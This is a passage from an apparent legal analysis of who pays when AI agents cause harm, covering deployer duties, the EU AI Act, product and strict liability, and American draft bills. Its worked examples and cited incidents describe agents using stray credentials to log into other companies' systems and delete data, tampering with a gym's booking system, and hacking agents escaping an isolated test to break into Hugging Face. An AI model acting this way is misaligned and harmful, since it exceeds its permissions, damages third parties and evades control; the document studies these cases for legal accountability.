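The main objection to deployer liability is that a deployer cannot inspect or repair the model. An employer using Workday's tools, for example, cannot read the rules the tools use to score applicants. Chang replies that the employer can still audit the results, overrule individual decisions, switch off features or end the contract. Chang cites these powers to argue that Workday is its customers' agent, but they are a reason to hold the customers responsible as well. Employers cannot inspect a clerk's reasoning either, and they manage the risk by choosing what the clerk may do and who checks the work.

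The retailer could have limited the agent to its own refund system, had someone on duty, or waited until Monday. Any of these might have saved the toy-maker's database, and none required understanding the model. The retailer also chose to clear the backlog cheaply over a weekend, and it would have kept the savings if all had gone well.

The reply is much weaker if the retailer did everything right. Suppose it gave the agent narrow permissions and had an employee watching, but on Friday night the developer released an update that made the agent more persistent, and the agent wiped the database before the employee could react. An employer-style rule would still make the retailer pay the $50,000. The toy-maker would have a defendant it could easily find, but the retailer could do little to prevent a repeat except stop using the product. Dismissing a dangerous clerk at least removes that clerk,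 but if the retailer dropped the product, every other shop running the updated model would still face the same danger. The retailer could try to recover the money from its suppliers, although Astris Law warns that vendors' terms usually push the risk onto the deployer.

Deployer liability therefore makes most sense for harms that come from the task, permissions or supervision, and less sense as the only liability. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the important gaps in American liability law are largest for model developers.

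### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets out what a responsible deployer should do, at least for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 26 the main duties are to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the training, competence and authority for it;
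- ensure that any input data the deployer controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and report risks and serious incidents to the provider and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them;
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when it makes or helps to make certain decisions about them.

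These duties were to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 26 would not apply to it. The Act also does not compensate victims, though the Munich court noted that it lets them complain to a regulator in addition to any claims they already have. But a company that neglected its duties under Article 26 would find it harder to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

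### When the deployer is an individual

The Act's duties do not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and some of these people now run capable agents. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an Australian's AI assistant had tampered with a gym's booking system. ASD (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, repeated the main facts in a public notice. The assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The user had not explicitly approved this. AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026) described the user as a technology professional who had run one of Anthropic's Claude models through a platform called OpenClaw, and reported that the incident was believed to be Australia's first known autonomous AI cyber attack.

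The law professor Jeannie Paterson argued that a deployer can be responsible for unintended harm if that harm was foreseeable, and that developers could also be exposed to liability, according to a summary in AInauten's *AI agents aren’t legally responsible for any harm that they cause*. Before August, few people would have expected a request for a gym class to end in hacking, but anyone who has since read about the case will find it harder to argue that such harm was unforeseeable.

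The loss here was trivial, but if a household's agent did $50,000 of damage, treating the household like an employer would seem harsh. An employer usually has revenue and insurance, and can treat accidents as a business expense. Someone who wanted a place in a gym class may have no insurance or business income to cover the damage.

### Agents from several firms

Deployer liability is harder to apply when one agent passes work to others. Srinivasan describes systems in which a coordinating agent splits up a task and chooses specialist agents, often from different companies, while it is running. Suppose the retailer's agent passes the disputed orders to a second firm's record-matching agent, which calls a third firm's database agent and describes the toy-maker's records as duplicates. The database agent then deletes them. No person chose this combination of agents, and the retailer may not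 know that the other two exist.

The usual legal rules do not fit this case well. The law on defective components assumes that a manufacturer selected the parts, but here an agent selected them mid-task. California's AB 316 stops each company from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not divide the loss among them. Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but the toy-maker first has to show what each one contributed, and Srinivasan notes that such handovers often leave no record. The employment comparison does not settle who pays either, because the retailer could say that the other firms' agents were independent contractors, for whom an employer is not normally liable.

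Srinivasan would require a log of every handover, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity linking it to its developer. Srinivasan suggests three possible rules for dividing the loss: letting the victim collect the full loss from any of the developers, splitting it according to fault, or presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

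All three rules divide the loss among developers. A supporter of deployer liability would instead make the retailer compensate the toy-maker first, since the retailer set the task and began the chain, and leave it to recover from the others. The toy-maker would not have to work out which agent was to blame, but it would still have to trace the deletion back to the retailer. That is difficult without the logs if the only agent that touched its database belonged to a company it had never heard of.

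## The case for making the developer answer for defects

A careful retailer can still lose control of its AI agent because of a developer's update. Product liability law offers a way to make the developer pay instead of the retailer. Under this approach, an AI system is a product like a car, and a company that sells an unsafe one should compensate anyone the product harms, including people who didn't buy it.

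Carmakers have long been liable to people they never dealt with. In 1916 New York's highest court let Donald MacPherson sue Buick after a wheel on his car collapsed, although a dealer had sold him the car and another firm had made the wheel. In 1969 California's Supreme Court let bystanders sue over defects in a car they had never chosen. The toy-maker whose database the retailer's agent wiped is this kind of bystander.

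The argument for treating AI the same way rests mostly on what developers know. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* as a model bill for American states to adopt. According to the bill's findings, developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe, yet they use contracts to push liability onto businesses that can barely test the model. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley argue in their summary of the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* that AI companies often rush products to market at the expense of safety and leave society to pay. A developer that expects to pay for a bad design has a reason to fix it, and one fix reaches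 every business that uses the model.

The victim still has to show a defect, unlike under proposals to make developers pay for any harm their systems do.

### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked brake line in one car out of ten thousand. A design defect is present in every unit because the design is unsafe. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger the maker knew or should have known about.

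A claimant could argue that an AI agent has a manufacturing defect, even though every copy of the software is identical. Some developers publish documents describing how they mean their models to behave. If one of these rules out using credentials that nobody gave the model, an agent that uses them has departed from its intended design, and under the usual American rule a maker is liable for such a departure however careful it was. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would probably weaken this argument, because it defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors".

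A failure-to-warn claim is simpler. The developer could easily have told the integrator how the model tends to handle passwords, so its silence is hard to excuse. But a warning protects only people who read it and can act on it, and the toy-maker would never have seen it. If the integrator had received a clear warning and ignored it, the toy-maker would have a stronger claim against the integrator than against the developer.

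### Two tests for an unsafe design

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two main American tests for design defects, both of which Florida's courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. To decide what is reasonable, courts weigh the harm the alternative would have prevented against its disadvantages, including expense and any loss of usefulness.

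The toy-maker has a good case under the consumer expectations test. No shopkeeper expects a refunds tool to find a password in an old email, log in to another company's system and erase it, and leaving the tool to run over a weekend is a foreseeable use. But people's expectations of AI agents are not yet settled, and the news keeps changing them. After a year of headlines about agents breaking into other people's computers, a developer might argue that ordinary buyers now expect such break-ins. If courts accepted this, agents would become less defective in law as their break-ins became better known. Courts could avoid that result by asking what safety people are *entitled* to expect, which is the European wording.

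The risk-utility test is easy to apply to the integrator. For decades, programs have prompted users to confirm deletions. Adding that step would have cost little, and it would have held the deletion until someone came in on Monday.

This test is much harder to apply to the developer. The fault in the model was its habit of pressing on past obstacles, and an expert cannot point to the part that produces the habit, because it came out of training as a whole. The toy-maker would have to describe a different way of training the model and show that it was available at the time, would have reduced the danger, and would not have ruined the product. The retailer was also paying for that persistence, since an agent that gave up at every obstacle would not have reduced the backlog. Finding out how a retrained model would behave may mean retraining it, which few people outside the developer could do.

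Chance also makes it harder for the toy-maker to prove that a safer design would have prevented its loss. Suppose the model misuses a stray password once in every 1,000 jobs like this one, and the toy-maker's expert shows that a retrained version would do so once in 1,500. The retrained model is safer, but it would still cause two losses for every three that the original causes, so the toy-maker cannot show that it would probably have saved this particular database. The alternative would have to more than halve the risk, to less than once in 2,000 jobs. American courts have used this reasoning mainly in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, and they might be more forgiving here.

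The toy-maker could get around these problems by giving the same task to a rival's model that was on sale at the time and comparing the results. A later model would be weaker evidence. One of Anthropic's newer models stopped an attack after identifying its target as real, which shows that developers can train for such restraint, but not that they could have done so when older models went on sale. The toy-maker could also propose a safeguard outside the model, such as a filter that blocks logins the customer has not approved, which an expert can specify and price. In California, under a 1978 decision, once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

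Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, courts would keep the existing tests but would also have to consider safeguards, including whether a person could have understood, directed and stopped the model in time, and how thoroughly the developer had tested it. A developer could not defeat a claim merely by pointing to an off switch that nobody could realistically use.

### Whether software is a product

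Courts developed product liability for tangible goods. Software companies license their programs or provide them as an online service, and much of what they produce is information, which courts are reluctant to call a product. In 1991 a US federal appeals court rejected a product-liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be.

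The question came before a court in a generative AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. She alleged, among other things, that the app was defectively designed because it did not properly check users' ages and made its characters seem like real people.

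In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in it, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Google stayed in the case partly because Garcia alleged that it had made a component of the app by helping to develop the underlying model. That part of the ruling matters to developers whose models other firms build into their own products.

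The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject.

Her distinction between an app and its ideas should be easier to apply to agents than to chatbots. A company can plausibly call a chatbot's harmful words expression, but deleting a supplier's database is an action, and the toy-maker's complaint has nothing to do with anybody's ideas. The toy-maker has a different problem in American law, because product liability covers injury and property damage but usually not purely financial loss, and courts disagree on whether data counts as property.

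### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury has divided the blame for a crash between the maker of a partly automated car and its driver. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

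In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's 33% share of that $129 million came to about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled with the families separately. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

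More than four-fifths of the $243 million is punitive damages, so the total is a poor guide to what a developer would owe for an ordinary design mistake. The percentages are more useful. If a jury divided the toy-maker's $50,000 in the same way, the developer would owe $16,500 and the toy-maker would have to seek the rest from the retailer. But McGee was supposed to be watching the road. A retailer that rents an agent sold as able to work alone has no duty to watch it from minute to minute, so a jury might well reverse the shares.

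The plaintiffs proposed three safer designs: software that would have stopped Autopilot from working on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In its brief supporting Tesla, the Chamber of Commerce objects that none of these was standard in 2019, and that the third could make cars brake for hazards that weren't there and cause other crashes. The Chamber adds that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that the plaintiffs found no car of the time that would have prevented the crash.

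The point about phantom braking is good, and a developer would make a similar one about an agent trained to give up more easily. The argument from industry custom is weaker, because General Motors had been selling a driver-assistance system with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways since 2017, and a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Electrek also argues that McGee trusted Autopilot because of how Tesla had marketed it. If so, Tesla had helped to create the expectations that the jury used to judge the car.

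In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of that compensation. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

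### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product, however the supplier delivers it. It applies to products that first reach the EU market or go into service there after 8 December 2026. An AI agent released by that date stays under the old law from 1985, although the new directive's preamble treats a substantial modification, including one made by an update, as a new release. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

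A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else make it, or sells it under their own name. The integrator would be the manufacturer of the customer-service agent, and the developer would be the manufacturer of a component, the model. Either can be liable if a defect in the model makes the agent defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

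A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. The victim does not have to prove that a safer design existed, the most awkward step in the American risk-utility test. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. But a product is not defective merely because the company or a rival later sells a better one.

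The rules on updates would change the result for the Friday-night release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control, and control includes being able to supply updates. A developer that hosts its own model keeps that control for as long as it offers the model.

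A manufacturer is also not liable if complying with the law caused the defect, or if it never put the product on the market or into service. The latter defence may cover models that a laboratory runs only in internal tests. A component maker can avoid liability by showing that the fault lay in the finished product's design or in the instructions it received, so the developer could blame the integrator for leaving out the confirmation step.

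The most controversial defence covers a defect that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. It protects developers of opaque models less than it seems to, because the test is what anyone could have discovered, whatever the company itself knew, and the relevant period lasts as long as the product is under the manufacturer's control. After the reports published in July 2026, a developer could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered that agents use stray credentials.

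The toy-maker still could not claim under the directive, because it is a company and only natural persons can claim. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that people do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. If the agent had wiped a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. The directive also removes the old €500 deduction for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The toy-maker and Hugging Face would each need an ordinary negligence claim under national law.

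The directive also eases the victim's burden of proof and stops a manufacturer from reducing its liability by pointing to another company's contribution to the harm. A European court applying it to the Key Largo crash could not have used McGee's carelessness to limit Tesla's payment to a third of the compensation.

### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. By late summer, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026).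 The German rules for apps, software and AI were due to apply from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay.

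National laws will also differ on the defence for undiscoverable defects. Finland will continue to disallow it, while Germany will keep it for most products, including software. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same defect in an agent.

### Two American proposals

No American federal statute settles whether AI is a product. Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill, which has not become law, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken express promises about the product. It would also be strictly liable for selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, even if it had taken "all possible care".

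For claims of careless design, the bill adopts the risk-utility test and requires the claimant to prove a reasonable alternative design. It makes an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, and a court could sometimes infer a defect from the kind of accident. The bill does not clearly apply the alternative-design requirement to strict liability claims. If courts did not apply it to them, a claimant who could not describe a better way to train the model might still win under strict liability.

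Deployers get gentler treatment. They would be liable as developers only if they substantially modified the system, or intentionally misused it and that misuse caused the harm. A use that the developer intended counts as neither. A deployer sued over a developer's defect could ask to leave the case, and the court would have to dismiss it if:

- the developer is a party to the case and within the court's jurisdiction;
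- the developer is solvent and able to pay any likely judgment;
- the deployer is not itself liable for modification or misuse.

If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, the deployer can be liable in its place and may then try to recover the money from the developer.

The retailer would probably get its dismissal. It used a refund agent to handle refunds, and leaving the agent alone all weekend with too much access was careless but hardly *intentional* misuse. A state-law negligence claim could survive, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. Read literally, though, the bill gives the toy-maker no right to sue, because it is a company. The section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, even though the bill's headings refer to liability for harm to a "business or consumer" and its definition of harm includes financial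 injury.

The Future of Life Institute's bill starts from the same premise but has no dismissal rule. It would treat the developer of a frontier model (a general-purpose model capable of serious harm) as the model's manufacturer under state product law. Deployers and distributors could also be liable for harm they helped cause. As under California's AB 316, no defendant could argue that the model acted autonomously. Developers could not shift these losses to their customers by contract. A court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to keep its test records.

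Under the institute's bill, a careless retailer would stay in the case alongside the developer. That seems the better rule here, since the retailer's poor supervision contributed to the harm, and dismissing the retailer would give it less reason to supervise properly next time. The senators' rule makes more sense for a small business that used the product exactly as its maker intended. Such a business would avoid paying lawyers for years to prove it was not at fault.

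### When the deployer has changed the product

Developers object that the system that causes harm, such as an agent that wipes a database, may be very different from the model they sold. Carmakers sell a finished product, but a model's customers write their own instructions, connect it to their own tools and sometimes train it further.

All three texts address this with an exception for substantial changes, and foreseeability is part of each test. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is treated as its manufacturer. Where no safety rule sets the threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and must create or increase a hazard. The AI LEAD Act requires a deliberate change that the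 developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Under the institute's bill, the developer must prove that an unforeseeable change caused the harm, and routine fine-tuning, prompts and ordinary configuration do not count.

The retailer did nothing that comes close to any of these thresholds. It gave a customer-service agent access to customer records and told it to clear a backlog, which is a normal use for such an agent. The objection is stronger in a dispute between the developer and the integrator, because the integrator chose the tools and left out the confirmation step. A model that is safe enough for drafting letters may be dangerous with permission to delete, and the developer did not grant that permission. A court might reasonably find the finished agent defective without finding a defect in the model.

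A developer that advertises its model as able to do almost anything will struggle to call any use unforeseeable. It could publish a long list of forbidden uses, which might protect it under the AI LEAD Act, because a deployer who knowingly ignored the list could be liable for intentional misuse. Under the directive, the test is reasonably foreseeable use, so a developer could not avoid liability by forbidding something it knew its customers did every day.

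The exceptions are hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Under the institute's bill, a developer remains the manufacturer if it knew or should have known that its release would enable the alteration. Users are well known to strip the safeguards from downloaded models, so a developer could be liable for damage done by a version it had never seen and could not withdraw.

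## The case for making developers pay even without fault

Suppose the developer of the retailer's agent tested its model for a year, used the best known training methods, and warned the integrator about stray passwords. The toy-maker would have no negligence claim against the developer and would struggle to prove a defect. Some lawyers would make the developer pay anyway, under a rule of strict liability. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that this would be fairer because it would shift the risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues from AI. The law already imposes strict liability for a few dangerous activities.

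### Rylands v. Fletcher

In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, and employers were not normally liable for the negligence of independent contractors.

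He still lost. Mr Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in 1868, but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. English courts have since confined it to harm to land or interests in land, so it would be little help to an English company whose servers an AI agent had broken into. American courts developed the rule into a broader one for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting and storing explosives.

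*Rylands* is a slightly awkward precedent for suing developers, because Rylands himself was more like a deployer. He paid others to build his reservoir, and their mistake let the water out. The rule applies to whoever carries on the dangerous activity, so a claimant suing a developer has to argue that building a highly capable model is itself such an activity, whoever later runs it.

### The American tests

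The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises the common law in its Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. The Second Restatement of Torts lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- whether it creates a high degree of risk to people or property;
- whether the harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
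- how far the activity is from common usage;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Courts weigh these six factors together, and an activity need not meet all of them. The Third Restatement replaced them with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm, including property damage, even when everyone takes reasonable care. It must also not be one of common usage.

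### Applying the factors to the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's test of hacking agents in July 2026 is a better candidate than most AI work, but it fits the factors unevenly.

The degree of risk is disputed. OpenAI allegedly admitted more than 80 losses of control, which suggests a high risk if many were serious. Anthropic found three break-ins in its own records, or about one in every 47,000 test runs. A laboratory that does tens of thousands of runs should still expect one eventually.

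The actual damage was modest, but the second factor concerns likely harm. The agents had got inside a company from which much of the industry downloads its models, and if they had altered those models, the damage could have spread to thousands of other businesses.

The most difficult factor for a claimant is showing that reasonable care could not have prevented the harm. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical company strictly liable after a toxic cargo leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. OpenAI has admitted that it saw warning signs in May and that its current monitoring would have caught the agents in time. These admissions are good evidence of negligence, but they also suggest that reasonable care would have prevented the harm. Hugging Face would therefore have to argue that agents this capable would have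 found another way out.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) blurs this distinction in its case for a strict-liability law. It argues that nobody can trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care, and that frontier AI is highly risky even with safeguards. The first claim is a reason to enforce negligence law, and only the second supports liability without fault.

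The common usage criterion favours Hugging Face at first sight, since very few companies set hundreds of hacking agents to work on a benchmark. But the commentary to the Third Restatement treats running power lines as common usage, even though only a few utilities do it, because the lines are everywhere and nearly everyone benefits from them. A developer could argue the same about AI models in general, but hardly about this benchmark test.

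The place factor suits reservoirs better than software. The nearest equivalent here is the network, because OpenAI's supposedly isolated machines had a route to the internet. The last factor helps OpenAI because it runs such tests to learn what safeguards its models need, but the Third Restatement dropped that factor.

Even if the hacking test qualified as abnormally dangerous, a court might class Hugging Face's spending on forensic experts and new credentials as financial loss rather than physical harm. No American court appears to have held that AI development is abnormally dangerous. A refund agent is much less likely to qualify than a hacking test, so the toy-maker can expect little help from the common law.

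### Weil's argument for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that courts should nevertheless treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

Weil first argues that negligence law misses some harms. In a negligence case, the court asks which reasonable precaution the defendant failed to take. If nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably leave other people's passwords alone, there was no such precaution to take, and the developer owes nothing. It could still have released the model later, run fewer copies or spent more on finding a solution, but courts rarely ask whether a careful company should have gone ahead at all. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it took reasonable precautions, so it has a reason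 to consider those options.

The gap may be wider for AI agents. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Weil's warning that an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) notes that few precedents define how careful AI companies have to be. Under strict liability, courts would not need to decide whether a company had been careful enough.

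Second, he argues that compensation cannot deter a disaster too large to pay for. A developer worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, whether the disaster costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. An extreme enough disaster would also leave no courts to order compensation.

Weil would make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal it. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally to punish malice or recklessness, but Weil would require neither. LawAI, a research institute, makes a related argument in a commentary on California's attempts to regulate AI. It argues that developers should face consequences for limited harms caused "in ways that suggest that catastrophic harm was reasonably likely". The Hugging Face intrusion is arguably such a case, since hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered.

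An example with invented numbers shows how the adjustment works. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $100 million a year. Its developer can pay only $50 billion, so its expected liability for the disaster is just $5 million a year, and it can ignore the other $95 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 5 chance each year of causing a smaller accident with $10 million in damage. To make up the missing $95 million, the court in the smaller case would award $95 million ÷ 0.2 = $475 million in punitive damages.

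| Developer's expected cost per year | Compensation only | With punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | $5 million | $5 million |
| Smaller accident, compensation | $2 million | $2 million |
| Smaller accident, punitive damages | $0 | $95 million |
| Total | $7 million | $102 million |

Suppose a safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve both risks. If courts award only compensation, the safeguard saves the developer $3.5 million, so a company that cared only about profit would not buy it. If courts also award punitive damages, it saves the developer $51 million, which equals the total reduction in expected harm.

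This works only if the same precaution reduces both risks. A developer might instead train away the small accidents without fixing the flaw that could cause the disaster. That would save the developer $97 million a year but reduce the expected harm by only $2 million, and it would remove the warning signs. Weil therefore wants the largest awards where the precaution that would have prevented the accident would also have most reduced the risk of disaster.

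The weakest part of the calculation is the 1 in 10,000 chance. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the punitive award would be $4.75 billion, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be $47.5 million. Expert estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ by more than a factor of 100, and a court would have to choose one.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The $475 million is 47.5 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, but Weil's award is mostly a charge for endangering such people. A 1993 decision is more helpful to Weil. The court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. But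 that defendant had acted in bad faith, and Weil's proposal would also cover developers that had not.

### The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two draft federal bills would make developers liable to third parties by statute, so courts would not have to stretch the law on explosives.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. According to the press release carried by Targeted News Service, the draft is meant to hold AI developers accountable for harms caused by their agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

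Trahan's draft addresses cases like the toy-maker's, in which an agent harms a third party, and the developer's year of testing would not be a defence. Hawley and Murphy's bill is less strict. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be liable under it for not reasonably restricting how well its models can hack, so one that had set such restrictions could avoid liability.

The other federal draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. The three announced an outline of AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the discussion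 draft followed about two weeks later.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits that description closely. No human intended the break-in, which is a problem for a claimant under the hacking statutes but would bring the case within the rule here. The toy-maker's loss fits too, because neither the developer nor the retailer wanted the agent to wipe the database. Deliberate misuse is harder to classify. If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank, the criminal intends the break-in and the developer does not, so the result depends on whose intention counts.

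### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published its own bill for American states to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It declares developing, training and releasing a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, so a court would not have to weigh the Restatement factors. Because development counts as well as release, the bill could cover a model's escape from an internal test. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would not override stronger state laws, so a state could adopt the bill even if Congress passed that act.

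The developer would be liable only for catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as any of the following:

- the death of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other assets vital to the state;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

Neither Hugging Face nor the toy-maker suffered losses on this scale, but the bill counts a year's total damage, so many small losses could qualify together. If the toy-maker's $40,000 restoration cost counts as property damage, just over 25,000 similar accidents caused by one model in a year would exceed $1 billion. If the total fell just short of that, none of the victims could claim under the bill, though they could still sue for negligence or a product defect.

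The bill makes only frontier developers liable. Deployers, integrators, cloud providers, universities and users are exempt unless they share management with the developer, but claimants can still sue them under other laws. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim can recover the whole loss from any of them, and that developer can then seek contributions from the others. Contracts that make a customer cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill are void.

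The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and controls a model capable of catastrophic harm. A state can change that threshold. The Future of Life Institute's summary applies the threshold to the model, but the bill applies it to the company. A company that had once done such a large run could therefore be liable for a smaller model, while a newcomer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would not be.

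Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm can sue within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. The state's attorney general can also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more where critical infrastructure is involved, since the limit does not apply there. The developer cannot argue that it was careful or that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, though it can still argue that its model did not cause the harm.

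Disputes over causation would be most difficult when someone deliberately misuses AI. The institute's example of a catastrophe is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. Courts sometimes treat a criminal's deliberate act as the sole legal cause of a harm, and the bill does not expressly prevent a developer from making that argument. LawAI separately warned US senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse of AI, so a strict-liability law that left this question to the courts might fail to cover some of the worst cases.

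### Useful models withheld

LawAI considers the risk to innovation the best argument against strict liability, but replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. On that view, a model that does more good than harm should still be worth releasing.

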